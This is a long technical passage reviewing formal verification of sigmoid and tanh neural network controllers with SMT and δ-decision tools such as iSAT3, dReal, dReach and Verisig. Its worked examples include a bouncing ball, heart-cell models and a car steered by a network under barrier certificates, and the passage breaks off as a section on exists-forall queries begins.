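Scheibler and colleagues studied sigmoid networks that control a cart on a rail, which has to balance a loosely attached pole. Each network chooses the force on the cart from the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the networks had 26 nodes.

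Scheibler and colleagues used bounded model checking. The formula contains one copy of the controller and the physics for each 20-millisecond time step, and iSAT3 searches for a run that reaches a given set of states within a fixed number of steps. iSAT3 does not accept differential equations, so they replaced the equations with a Runge–Kutta scheme, a standard method for numerical simulation, with ten substeps per time step. The replacement alone produced over 400 constraints per time step.

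With this direct translation, three steps took 660 seconds on a simple property and four exceeded the 900-second limit. The solver recomputed hundreds of intermediate variables in a bad order and discarded small improvements that it would have needed later. Scheibler and colleagues then added five functions to iSAT3 that compute the network's action and the next state together, which left only five variables per step. With these functions, three steps took 0.4 seconds, and 500 steps, or ten seconds of balancing, took 75 seconds. On a harder property, which required reasoning backwards from outputs to inputs, the direct translation handled two steps, while the new functions handled ten, the most they report, in 1.74 seconds.

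Scheibler and colleagues used 1,024-bit numbers for the 500-step run because, over thousands of operations, outward rounding in double precision makes the intervals too wide to be useful. The rounding keeps the arithmetic sound but does not cover the difference between the Runge–Kutta scheme and the true motion of the pole, so an unsat result applies only to the simulator. Scheibler and colleagues concluded that only very basic safety properties were within reach.

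### Larger networks since then

Grundt and colleagues tested iSAT again on 16 networks of 24 to 500 hidden neurons that output braking advice for a train, and on two networks of 588 and 1,176 neurons that classify handwritten digits. They compared three encodings of the sigmoid: the product form with exp, a staircase with steps of 0.5, and a new propagator that handles σ in one operation. On a first set of 64 train queries, with a limit of four hours per query, the new propagator finished 36, the product form 32 and the staircase 26.

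A more demanding property required the network to advise braking whenever the train ahead is less than 400 metres away and the speed is between 20 and 80 metres per second. With the new propagator, iSAT proved this for six of the 16 networks, the largest of which had 200 neurons. With the product form, it proved the property for two. The training data contained no trains closer than 400 metres, so apart from the boundary these proofs cover inputs for which test accuracy would be weak evidence of how the networks behave.

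For the digit networks, Grundt and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 1% of its range and ran one query per wrong digit for each image, 360 in all. The new propagator refuted 119 and timed out on the other 241, and the product form performed almost identically. An image is verified only if the solver refutes all nine of its queries, so the share of images verified is lower than the share of queries refuted.

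Exact methods have performed worse. Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023), in *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks in Predictive Maintenance Applications*, trained small networks on sensor data from an electric motor and asked whether small input changes could move an output by more than 0.1 or 1. Z3 and Yices2 do not accept sigmoid or tanh. With a one-hour limit per query, cvc5 solved none of the 60 queries on smooth networks, and MathSAT solved seven, all on sigmoid networks with at most 32 neurons. MathSAT solved 29 of the 30 queries on ReLU networks.

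All seven answers were unsat and concerned the limit of 1. Guidotti and colleagues had scaled the data to [0, 1] or [−1, 1], so this limit is at least half the range of the outputs, and the proofs are weak evidence of robustness. On the ReLU networks, every query with the limit of 0.1 was satisfiable. If the same is true of the sigmoid networks, MathSAT's failures on those queries fit the weakness described above, since it would have had to confirm solutions that involve exp.

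None of these four experiments included dReal, so they do not show whether it would have been faster. For larger networks, researchers have mostly moved to specialised verifiers that propagate bounds layer by layer, such as αβ-CROWN.

### When exactness is worth having

A tie is harmless for most output bounds because a small margin removes it. If a network's last layer clamps a steering command at 15 degrees, the engineer can ask whether the command exceeds 15.001 degrees, and the difference has no practical effect.

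Relaxing a claim does not help when the relaxed claim is useless. Stability is the main example, because the rate of change of the Lyapunov function V goes to zero at the equilibrium. For the system ẋ = −x³ with V = x², that rate is −2x⁴. The relaxed claim that V increases at a rate of at most 0.001 is provable, but it does not imply convergence. CAD proves the original claim, that V decreases everywhere except at the origin, by checking one point on each side of it, −1 and 1.

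Identities such as σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1 are another case. The two sides of the query "σ(x) + σ(−x) > 1" are equal for every x, so excluding a region cannot help. Substituting u for e^x turns the left side into u/(1 + u) + 1/(1 + u), which equals 1 for every positive u, and a polynomial solver proves this exactly. The new query covers every positive u, so an unsat answer carries over to the original query, but a sat answer in such a translation may not, because the translation drops the relation between u and x.

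Both examples are small, and each needed either polynomial dynamics or a suitable substitution. Isac and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no algorithm guaranteed to stop with a correct exact answer for smooth networks in general.

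## Case 1: dReach and the reachability of hybrid systems

The proofs about the cart and pole applied only to a simulator because iSAT3, unlike dReach, does not accept differential equations. A dReach user describes a hybrid system in a text file that gives the equation, invariant, guards and resets of each mode, and the set of states to avoid. dReach turns the file into a single formula and passes it to dReal. dReach's developers at Carnegie Mellon University tried it mainly on models from biology, which became the first large test of δ-decisions.

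### The question and its formula

Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, put two limits on the question. The system may jump between modes at most k times, and it may stay in each mode for at most M units of time. Within these limits, there are two possible answers:

- safe: the system cannot reach the unsafe set
- δ-unsafe: the δ-weakened system can reach the δ-weakened unsafe set

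They correspond to unsat and δ-sat, so "safe" is exact. The weakening loosens every part of the description, including the guards, resets and invariants.

Take a ball that falls from 5 metres without air resistance and leaves the floor with 90% of its impact speed. Can it rise to 4.1 metres after one bounce? The state x consists of the height h and the velocity v, and there is one mode for falling and one for rising. Let y₁(t, x) be the state that the ball reaches from x after falling for time t, and y₂(t, x) the same for rising. For k = 1, the formula asks for states x₁, x₁′, x₂, x₂′ and durations t₁, t₂ in [0, M] that satisfy all of the following:

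| part | constraint | for the ball |
|---|---|---|
| initial set | init(x₁) | h = 5, v = 0 |
| flow, mode 1 | x₁′ = y₁(t₁, x₁) | it falls for time t₁ |
| invariant, mode 1 | for all s in [0, t₁]: inv₁(y₁(s, x₁)) | h ≥ 0 and v ≤ 0 |
| guard and reset | jump(x₁′, x₂) | h = 0; the new v is −0.9 times the old |
| flow, mode 2 | x₂′ = y₂(t₂, x₂) | it rises for time t₂ |
| invariant, mode 2 | for all s in [0, t₂]: inv₂(y₂(s, x₂)) | h ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 |
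| unsafe set | unsafe(x₂′) | h ≥ 4.1 |

The invariants need a "for all" quantifier because a trajectory could otherwise leave the permitted region and return before its endpoint, like a ball that passes through a table and ends up beneath it. The invariants also force the jump, because the guard only permits the ball to bounce at h = 0, while the invariant h ≥ 0 prevents it from falling further.

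The ball rises to 0.81 · 5 = 4.05 metres, so the exact query is false. At its default δ of 0.001, dReach must return "safe". At δ = 0.1, the unsafe set grows to h ≥ 4.0, and dReach may return δ-unsafe. The same δ loosens constraints in metres and in metres per second. It also loosens a flow only at its end, through |x₁′ − y₁(t₁, x₁)| ≤ δ, so a δ-unsafe answer does not show how the ball would respond to wind throughout the fall.

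For larger k, the formula contains one copy of the flow per step and an "or" over the possible modes, and the SAT solver chooses the sequence of modes. If the equations don't fully determine the motion, for example because of an unknown disturbance, the formula would have to state that a whole trajectory respecting the invariant exists. Gao and colleagues conjecture that first-order formulas cannot express this in general. They therefore assume that at each moment either all trajectories from a given start satisfy the invariant or none does.

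Exact bounded reachability is undecidable even for simple hybrid systems. The δ-version is decidable, and it is as hard as deciding the formulas that encode it. It is NP-complete for polynomial systems without invariants, up to one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy when invariants add "for all" conditions, and PSPACE-complete for systems with general differential equations.

### Differential equations as contractors

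Most differential equations have no closed-form solution, so dReal needs interval bounds on y₁ and y₂ that come from the equations themselves. Validated integration provides them, one time step after another. The equation ẏ = y(1 − y) with y(0) = 0.5 is a convenient example because its solution is the sigmoid σ(t). One step of length 0.5 goes like this:

1. Guess a box that might contain the solution during the whole step, say B = [0.5, 0.7].
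2. Compute the Picard–Lindelöf operator, which adds [0, 0.5] times the range of the right-hand side on B to the starting value. Interval arithmetic gives 0.5 + [0, 0.5] · [0.15, 0.35] = [0.5, 0.675]. This lies inside B, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem there is exactly one solution, and it stays in [0.5, 0.675] during the step. If the result did not fit, the program would try another box or a shorter step.
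3. Use a Taylor series with this box as the bound for the remainder. The second derivative y(1 − y)(1 − 2y) lies in [−0.119, 0] there, so y(0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.25 + 0.125 · [−0.119, 0], which is within [0.610, 0.625]. The true value is about 0.6225.

The next step starts from the interval [0.610, 0.625]. *Monitoring Bounded LTL Properties Using Interval Analysis* (2015) names two libraries that work this way, VNODE and CAPD. Since dReal 4 no longer installs CAPD, repeating the runs below apparently requires an older version.

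Gao and colleagues built three contractors from such enclosures in their 2013 paper on differential equations. For the ball, the time contractor cuts the possible durations of the fall into slices of, for example, 0.001 seconds and keeps those in which the enclosed height can be zero. Only [1.010, 1.011] remains. The forward contractor then bounds the impact velocity between −9.91 and −9.89. The reset turns this into a rebound speed of at most 8.92, and the enclosed height stays below 4.07 during the rise. This is less than 4.1, so the answer is "safe".

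The backward contractor runs the equation in reverse by flipping the sign of the right-hand side. If the starting height were unknown and the ball had to rebound to 4.5 metres, the contractor would raise the lower limit on the starting height to about 5.56 metres. Invariants help all three contractors by ruling out any slice in which the whole enclosure violates them.

Gao and colleagues prove that the contractors lose no solutions, so the search remains δ-complete as long as the enclosures narrow along with the boxes. Their pseudocode does not quite match the proof, because the loop for forward pruning stops before the last time slice. A program that followed it literally could discard a real solution and wrongly return unsat.

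Enclosures also widen for reasons unrelated to the system. Suppose the states of a frictionless oscillator circle the origin, and a program encloses them in an upright square after every eighth of a turn. Each new square must contain the previous one tilted by 45 degrees, so it is √2 times as wide. After one full turn the enclosure is 16 times as wide, although the true set has kept its size. Integration libraries reduce this wrapping effect with tilted boxes, but they do not always succeed. Gao, Kong and colleagues report a system with three variables on which CAPD's enclosures blew up and dReach did not finish in reasonable time. The system has a stable equilibrium at (2, −2, 1), and the reachability tool Flow* enclosed its motion tightly.

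### Two models of a heart cell

When neighbouring cells stimulate a heart muscle cell, the voltage across its membrane rises sharply and then falls back. This pulse, the action potential, makes the muscle contract. *Parameter Synthesis for Cardiac Cell Hybrid Models Using δ-Decisions* (Liu, Kong et al., 2014) compares two published models of the action potential, Bueno-Cherry-Fenton (BCF) and Fenton-Karma (FK). Each has four modes, and the cell fires when it reaches mode 4. The variables in both are the voltage u and the state of two membrane gates, and BCF has a third gate. All eleven runs used δ = 10⁻⁴. The table lists seven of them, with the number of variables in each formula.

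| question | model | variables | answer | time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cell fire at a stimulus of 0.9 to 1.1? | BCF | 53 | δ-sat | 303 s |
| the same | FK | 53 | δ-sat | 216 s |
| Does it fire at a stimulus of 0 to 0.25? | BCF | 53 | unsat | 2.09 s |
| the same | FK | 53 | unsat | 0.78 s |
| Can the voltage follow a "spike-and-dome" curve? | BCF | 89 | δ-sat | 7,904 s |
| the same, with two parameters free | FK | 119 | unsat | 0.06 s |
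| Does the cell fire if the parameter τ_o1 is below 0.006? | BCF | 62 | unsat | 0.76 s |

The unsat answers for weak stimuli prove that both models filter out small disturbances, as a healthy cell should. The δ-sat answers are weaker, but Liu and colleagues supported the first two by simulating some of the trajectories dReach found.

The models gave different results on the spike-and-dome question. In cells from the outer layer of the heart's ventricles, the voltage spikes, dips and rises again. Liu and colleagues added three modes to describe this. In mode 6, the voltage has to stay between 1.0 and 1.15. Once the time reaches 30 milliseconds, the system may move from mode 6 to mode 7, where the voltage has to stay between 1.18 and 2.0. The FK model could not reach mode 7, so Liu and colleagues concluded that it is unsuitable for studying these cells.

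The proof is narrower than this conclusion, because only the stimulus and two of FK's parameters could vary, each within a fixed range. In a later overview, *A Model Checking-based Analysis Framework for Systems Biology Models*, Liu (2020) writes that unsat rules out a behaviour "no matter which parameter values are used" and gives FK as the example, but the solver established this only for values within those ranges.

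The encoding also has a problem. The voltage changes continuously, so it cannot be at most 1.15 at the end of mode 6 and at least 1.18 at the start of mode 7 unless the jump resets it, and the paper mentions no reset. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is far too small to account for the difference. As described, the query has no solution for any cell model, so BCF should have returned unsat too. The file that produced BCF's δ-sat must therefore differ from the description. Without that file, we cannot tell whether FK failed because of its biology or because the added modes contradict each other. An answer after 0.06 seconds would fit either explanation.

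The sample file in *dReach* (Kong, Gao and colleagues, 2015), the paper that presents the tool, models a bouncing ball with air resistance but gives the resistance the wrong sign, so the air speeds up the ball as it falls. The version on the dReal website has the correct sign. dReach accepts both versions because it has no information about the physics beyond the file.

Liu and colleagues also looked for parameter values at which the BCF cell stops firing, which can lead to dangerous heart rhythms. For τ_o1 they used binary search, moving down after each δ-sat and up after each unsat, and found a threshold of 0.006. The result in the last row of the table proves that the cell never fires below this threshold. The claim that it fires above the threshold relies on δ-sat answers.

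Another of their conditions, 6.2 · τ_so1 + τ_so2 ≥ 9.9, was fitted to such thresholds by linear regression, so no single run proves the whole condition. The inequality also seems to be reversed. In the searches, the cell failed when τ_so1 was small, and the example diseased cell, with τ_so1 = 1.2 and τ_so2 = 1.0, gives 8.44, which is below 9.9.

### Verisig: a network as a hybrid system

Nothing in this method is specific to biology, and Ivanov and colleagues saw that it also fits neural networks. For a fixed number z, the sigmoid's differential equation implies that the function g(t) = σ(tz) satisfies

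ġ = z · g · (1 − g), g(0) = 0.5, g(1) = σ(z)

Integrating this quadratic differential equation over one unit of time therefore gives the neuron's output. This time is artificial and unrelated to the time in which the controlled machine moves. The equation for tanh is similar.

Verisig gives each layer a mode and each neuron two variables, one for the weighted sum z and one for g. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two layers, which has two sigmoid neurons and a linear output:

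u = 3σ(0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.2), with x₁ in [2, 3] and x₂ in [1, 2]

The hybrid system starts in a mode that lasts no time. The first jump computes the weighted sums, which lie in [0.9, 1.4] and [0.9, 1.5], and sets both g variables to 0.5. In the next mode, each g follows its equation until t = 1, when it reaches σ(z). The last jump computes u, which lies between 5.69 and 6.49. With L = 2 and N = 2, the system has the L + 1 = 3 modes and 2N = 4 variables of the general construction, plus a clock and the output. Deeper networks repeat the middle mode with new weights.

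Although this translation makes the problem δ-decidable, Ivanov and colleagues ran their experiments on Flow* instead of dReach, as they found it more scalable. In describing dReach's limits, they write that it "could handle more than a few dozen variables", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing.

Flow* encloses all reachable states with Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an interval for the error. If the enclosure does not overlap the unsafe set, the system is safe. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Flow* uses no δ and never returns δ-sat, so Verisig's published proofs, which rely on Flow*, are not δ-decisions.

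One experiment used Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must swing back and forth to get up a hill. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. Developers usually consider the task solved if the average reward over 100 trials is at least 90. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. They had to split this range into 13 pieces because the network behaves very differently from different starting positions, and the enclosures would otherwise become too wide. Flow* proved the property for 12 pieces, taking 8 to 24 minutes each. It failed on the piece from −0.6 to −0.59, and a simulation starting at −0.6 then gave a reward of 88, which is a real counterexample.

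In the other experiment, a tanh network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons steered a quadrotor along a planned path. Flow* proved that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of the plan for 30 steps. The proof allows the starting horizontal position to be off by up to 5 centimetres in each direction, but the height and all speeds must start at exactly their nominal values. Checking all 16 pieces of this square of starting positions took seven and a half hours in total.

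To test scaling, Ivanov and colleagues trained Mountain Car networks with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 128 neurons per layer, and bounded the output of each network alone for a small range of inputs. The running time with Flow* grew linearly with the number of layers, since each layer adds one more mode of the same kind. A mixed-integer linear program that replaced each sigmoid with about 100 line segments was faster on small and shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth. These tests did not include the car, so they do not show how the running time of a closed-loop proof grows.

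### Long horizons and wide initial sets

In a closed loop, a network with two hidden layers takes at least three jumps per control step, so the 100 steps of Mountain Car take more than 300. In the 2013 paper, the longest run on a heart model had 55 jumps and took five and a half hours, compared with 43 seconds for 3 jumps. All the runs on that model returned δ-sat, so the solver had to find only one trajectory each time, whereas proving safety requires excluding every trajectory that reaches an unsafe state.

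Wide initial sets take a long time to verify because they have to be split. The quadrotor proof split each of two coordinates into four pieces. Splitting all six coordinates this way would give 4,096 pieces, and at the average of 28 minutes per piece, the proof would take about 80 days on one machine.

A proof that a system is safe for k jumps does not rule out a collision at jump k + 1. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2013), in *Delta-Complete Reachability Analysis (Part I)*, therefore paired bounded reachability with reasoning about invariants, which here are sets of states that no trajectory can leave. A barrier certificate describes such a set, and the solver can check the certificate without integrating any differential equation.

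## Case 2: a car steered by a tanh network

*Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues, 2018) uses dReal to check a barrier certificate for a car steered by a tanh network. The certificate covers all future time, whereas the closed-loop tools reviewed in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) cover only a fixed time horizon.

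### The car and its network

The model is a Dubins car, which moves at a constant speed V and can change only its turn rate u. When the target path is a straight line, two errors describe the car's state. The distance error d is how far the car is to the left of the path, with negative values on the right. The angle error θ is how far the car points to the left of the path's direction. They change as follows:

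ḋ = V sin θ, θ̇ = −u

A positive u turns the car to the right. The network computes u from the two errors with one hidden layer of N neurons and one output neuron:

u = tansig(v₁a₁ + … + v_N a_N + c), where aᵢ = tansig(pᵢd + qᵢθ + bᵢ)

Here tansig is MATLAB's fast version of tanh. A network of this shape has 4N + 1 weights and biases, or 4,001 for N = 1,000. Tuncali and colleagues trained the networks with an evolutionary search that favoured parameters that kept the simulated car close to a path of straight segments.

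In the initial set X₀, the car is at most 1 unit from the path and at most π/16 (about 11 degrees) off the path's direction. The unsafe set U contains every state in which the car is more than 5 units from the path or roughly 90 degrees or more off its direction. The region D lies between the two sets.

### Fitting and checking the barrier

The barrier certificate has the form B = W − ℓ, where W is a quadratic function of d and θ, and ℓ is a positive number. Tuncali and colleagues find them in five steps:

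1. Simulate the car from random starting states in D.
2. Use a linear program to choose the coefficients of W so that W is positive and decreases along the simulated trajectories. These conditions are linear in the coefficients, although W is quadratic in the state.
3. Ask dReal for a violation, with γ = 10⁻⁶: ∃ x ∈ D : x ∉ X₀ and ∇W(x) · f(x) ≥ −γ
4. If dReal returns a point, simulate the car from there, add the new constraints to the linear program and go back to step 2.
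5. After unsat, choose ℓ and ask two more queries: whether some x in X₀ has W(x) > ℓ, and whether some x in U has W(x) ≤ ℓ. If either has a solution, try another ℓ by binary search.

The procedure gives up if the linear program has no solution or the number of attempts reaches a limit.

A one-neuron controller, u = tanh(0.5d + 2θ) with V = 1, is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose the linear program first returns W = d² + 3θ². A car at d = 2 and θ = 0 drives parallel to the path, so d does not change. The rate of change of W is 2d · 0 − 6θ · u = 0, and the point is a real counterexample. The same point rules out this W for every controller, because u is multiplied by θ = 0.

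Suppose the next candidate is W = d² + 2dθ + 3θ². At the same point, its rate of change is −(2d + 6θ)u = −4 tanh(1) ≈ −3.05. W decreases everywhere in D at a rate of at least about 0.14. W is at most about 1.51 on X₀, and the ellipse W ≤ ℓ first touches the unsafe set at ℓ ≈ 4.9, so any ℓ between these two values works. With ℓ = 3, a car starting in X₀ provably stays within 2.12 units of the path.

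Leaving X₀ out of the main query also leaves out the origin, where W cannot strictly decrease. The barrier proof only requires W to decrease on the edge of the ellipse, which lies outside the interior of X₀. Because the trained networks have biases, a car with zero error may not stay at zero error, but the proof does not require it to.

The proof therefore does not show that the car settles on the path. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) trained controllers for nearly the same task and found that the controllers usually respected the safety limits but could be poor at stabilising the car.

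The proof also does not cover bends in the path, because the angle error jumps there. The guarantee carries over to the next straight stretch only if the state after the jump is still inside the ellipse.

### Results for 10 to 1,000 neurons

Each row below averages 30 runs with different random simulations. An iteration is one linear program followed by one dReal query.

| hidden neurons | iterations | time per dReal query (s) | total time (s) |
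|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.25 | 55 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 32 |
| 40 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 40 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 49 |
| 70 | 2.8 | 15.6 | 122 |
| 80 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 43 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 43 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 35 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 379.8 | 746 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 379.4 | 643 |
| 700 | 1.0 | 19.1 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 50.4 | 153 |

Tuncali and colleagues conclude that the method scales well. But the query for 300 neurons took more than seven times as long as the one for 1,000, which they attribute to dReal's search heuristics. The 30 runs in each table row differ in their simulations, so they give little evidence of how much the time would vary between networks of the same width. Twelve networks are too few to separate the effect of width from the effect of particular weights.

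### What the margin γ adds

If the main query is unsat, W falls faster than γ = 10⁻⁶ per unit of time throughout D. The margin γ covers the case where the ellipse touches X₀ at a corner, a point the query excludes. Since W falls faster than γ at all nearby points outside X₀, by continuity it falls at a rate of at least γ at the corner too. With γ = 0, the rate there could be zero, and the barrier condition would fail.

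The number 10⁻⁶ means little without the scale of W. Multiplying W and ℓ by 1,000 leaves the ellipse unchanged but makes W fall 1,000 times as fast, so the same γ is much easier to meet. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses this freedom to limit how steep its Lyapunov networks are.

The scale of W matters for δ too. Tuncali and colleagues give γ but not δ. At dReal's default δ of 0.001, the weakened query is satisfied wherever the rate of change of W is at least −0.001001, so δ loosens the condition a thousand times more than γ tightens it. In the one-neuron example, the slowest decrease is 0.14, so dReal must return unsat. If the linear program had returned W divided by 1,000, the slowest decrease would be 0.00014, and dReal could return a spurious counterexample. Multiplying W by a large constant before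 the query avoids this.

A spurious point cannot produce a false proof here, but it can stall the loop. The simulation from that point may add only constraints that the current W already satisfies, so the linear program can keep returning the same W until the procedure reaches its limit and ends without a conclusion.

The barrier condition applies only where B = 0. Given that equation, dReal would weaken it to the band |B| ≤ δ. Tuncali and colleagues avoid the equation by requiring W to decrease throughout D. This is stricter than necessary, so the method can miss barriers that are valid only near their boundary.

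Zhao and colleagues put their margins into the training instead. Their loss function penalises a barrier network B unless it is clearly negative on samples from X₀, clearly positive on samples from U and clearly decreasing at samples where it is close to zero. These margins make a later check more likely to succeed, but the solver proves a margin only if its query includes one.

The most useful margin comes from a physical disturbance. Wei and colleagues add to ∇V · f the largest increase that a disturbance of a given size could cause, and require the total to stay negative. In the one-neuron example, wind that pushes the car sideways at speed w raises the rate of change of W by at most |2d + 2θ| · w, which is below 13.2w inside the safe rectangle. A decrease of 0.14 can therefore offset a drift of about 1% of the car's speed, while a decrease of 10⁻⁶ can offset less than a ten-millionth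 of that speed.

### Two ways to write the network

There are two basic ways to put a network into a query. The user can substitute the whole network into one nested expression, leaving only the inputs as variables, or give every neuron its own variable and equation. Researchers who optimise over trained networks call these the reduced-space and full-space formulations, as in *Formulations and scalability of neural network surrogates in nonlinear optimization problems* (2024). The main query of Tuncali and colleagues has only the car's state as a variable, which is the nested form, but their paper does not include the file they gave to dReal.

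The two forms have the same exact solutions, and an unsat answer is equally strong for both. They differ in what δ loosens. Consider a network with two hidden layers and inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1:

a₁ = tanh(x₁), a₂ = tanh(x₁ + x₂)

b = tanh(10a₁ − 10a₂)

y = 20b

Since x₂ is never negative, a₂ is at least a₁, so y is at most 0. The answer to the query "can y reach 0.1?" is therefore no. In the nested form, δ = 0.001 lowers the threshold to 0.099, which y still cannot reach, so dReal must return unsat.

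With one equation per neuron, the following values satisfy every weakened constraint:

x₁ = x₂ = 0, a₁ = 0.001, a₂ = −0.001, b = 0.02, y = 0.4

Each of the first two neurons is off by 0.001. Their difference is 0.002 where it should be 0, and the weights amplify this error to 0.02 and then 0.4. dReal may return this point as δ-sat, although the real network outputs 0 for these inputs.

| | nested expression | one equation per neuron |
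|---|---|---|
| variables that the search can split | 2 | 6 |
| equations | 0 | 4 |
| permitted answers at δ = 0.001 | unsat | unsat or δ-sat |
| δ below which dReal must return unsat | 0.1 | about 0.00024 |

Tanh never magnifies an error because its slope is at most 1, but the weights can. If the outputs of one layer are off by at most e, and the absolute values of the weights into each neuron of the next layer sum to at most r, then the next layer's outputs are off by at most r · e + δ. With r = 20, as in the example, the error bound grows from δ to 21δ and then to 421δ at the output. Another layer of the same kind would raise it to 8,421δ. These are worst cases, since neurons with outputs near −1 or 1 pass on much less of the error.

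Width has a similar effect. If the output weights of a 1,000-neuron steering network average 0.5 in absolute value, an error of 0.001 in every neuron can shift the final sum by 0.5. When the sum is near zero, this changes the steering command, which ranges from −1 to 1, by about 0.46. We could conclude little about the car from a δ-sat answer to such a formula.

*Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (2022) notes that intermediate forms are possible. For the car, a sensible one introduces a variable for the steering command u and for nothing else inside the network. The equation u = h(d, θ) then has a slack of δ, so the steering may be wrong by up to 0.001. An engineer can judge whether an error of that size matters.

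### How the encoding affects the search

For a network with 1,000 hidden neurons, the nested query has two variables, while the query with one equation per neuron has at least 1,003. By default, dReal splits the variable with the widest range, as *Evaluating Branching Heuristics in Interval Constraint Propagation for Satisfiability* describes. Suppose one neuron is a = tanh(20d + 20θ) and the search has narrowed d and θ to [−0.1, 0.1]. Their ranges are 0.2 wide, but a still covers almost all of [−1, 1], so dReal splits a next. On the half where a is positive, d + θ is also positive. This removes half of the square of (d, θ) values along its diagonal, but neither variable's range shrinks, so the split gains almost nothing.

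The same paper points out that one split on an irrelevant variable can double the running time. In its tests on 896 queries with more than seven variables, dReal's default rule solved 292 within half an hour each. These tests left out a family of queries that had many variables but needed no splitting. Having many variables therefore slows dReal mainly when contractors cannot settle the query without splitting.

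The nested form is also faster in optimisation. Schweidtmann and Mitsos (2018), in *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded*, searched for the guaranteed minimum of a network with 47 tanh neurons. The nested form reduced the problem from 101 variables to 2 and their solver's time from 84 seconds to 0.44. Their solver bounds functions with curves and straight lines, which are usually tighter than dReal's intervals, so we can't assume the same speedup for dReal.

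They also compared four ways of writing tanh with exponentials. The nested form, 1 − 2/(e^(2x) + 1), where x occurs once, took 0.73 seconds, while the other three took between 10 and 23 seconds. MATLAB's tansig uses 2/(1 + e^(−2x)) − 1, which also contains x only once.

### Why 1,000 neurons were feasible

In the nested form, the work is roughly the number of boxes times the work of evaluating the network on one box. The work per box grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. The number of boxes depends on the two inputs and on how tight the intervals are. Cutting the safe rectangle into squares with sides of 0.05 gives about 12,600 boxes, so one pass with 1,000 neurons needs under 13 million interval evaluations of tanh. That takes seconds, but only because the network has two inputs.

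The quadratic W helps as well. The network enters the query only through the steering command:

∇W · f = (∂W/∂d) · V sin θ − (∂W/∂θ) · u

Zhao and colleagues use a neural network as the barrier, which adds the network's derivatives to the formula. But the barrier network has only 10 neurons, and their controller has 5.

Depth undermines the calculation because each layer widens the intervals it receives. In the two-layer example, suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie in [0, 0.1]. Because x₁ occurs in both neurons, interval arithmetic gives a₁ − a₂ an upper bound of 0.1, although its true maximum is 0. The next two weights raise the bound on y to about 15. Getting that bound below 0.1 near the origin requires shrinking the range of x₁ to about 0.0005. A third hidden layer with weights of the same size could require ranges 20 times smaller, even though it adds only a few neurons.

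Schweidtmann and Mitsos measured the effects of width and depth with their own solver. It took less than 10 seconds on networks with a single hidden layer of up to 700 neurons. With 20 neurons per layer, the time grew roughly exponentially as the number of hidden layers increased from one to six. The 1,000-neuron result for the car is therefore a result about wide, shallow networks with two inputs.

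Later work on certificates has moved away from dReal for larger networks. Wei and colleagues note that the earlier Lyapunov studies with dReal used two-layer networks. They say dReal is slow partly because it uses function values without derivatives, and partly because it runs only on CPUs. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) compares dReal with a method that bounds each layer by linear functions. The newer method was substantially faster on identically trained tanh networks and could handle much larger ones.

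### The network in the car

Tuncali and colleagues ran simulations in MATLAB and checked queries with dReal, and they acknowledged that the two tools may compute exponentials and store weights slightly differently. They made two assumptions to deal with this. The first is that they use MATLAB's results only to suggest candidates for W, which is harmless because dReal checks each candidate afterwards. The second is that the deployed controller uses the same weights and functions as the dReal query.

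Taken literally, the second assumption is false for any real controller, because computers round their results. The choice of formula also matters a little. MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, states that tansig is mathematically equal to tanh but can give very small numerical differences.

The assumption can be met exactly for the weights. The verifier in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) treats the stored 64-bit weights as exact real numbers and rounds outward from there, so the query and the deployed network have identical weights. The arithmetic remains a problem. Manino and colleagues point out that ONNX, the common exchange format for networks, omits implementation details needed to check the actual arithmetic.

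The margin γ can cover the remaining error. In the one-neuron example, a steering error of e changes the rate at which W falls by at most |2d + 6θ| · e, which is below 19.5e inside the safe rectangle. With γ = 10⁻⁶, the proof tolerates steering errors up to about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Double precision easily stays within this limit for such a small network. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding a single number just below 1 can cause an error of 3 × 10⁻⁸, so a few operations could exceed the limit. The proof would still succeed with γ = 0.1 and would then tolerate steering errors of 0.005.

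Delay is likely to be a larger discrepancy than rounding. In the formula, the network adjusts the steering continuously, while the software in a car does so at intervals and holds the command in between. If the command is out of date by τ, d and θ have each changed by at most τ, because the speed and turn rate are at most 1 here. The command is then wrong by at most 2.5τ, and the rate of change of W by at most about 49τ. By this crude bound, the full decrease of 0.14 allows a delay of about 0.003 time units, and a margin of 10⁻⁶ allows only 2 × 10⁻⁸.

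## Case 3: choosing a controller with "exists-forall" queries

In the car example, a linear program proposed the function W and dReal only checked it. dReal can also take on the whole design problem, if the user asks whether some choice of parameters works for every state:

∃ p ∈ P : ∀ x ∈ X : c(p, x)

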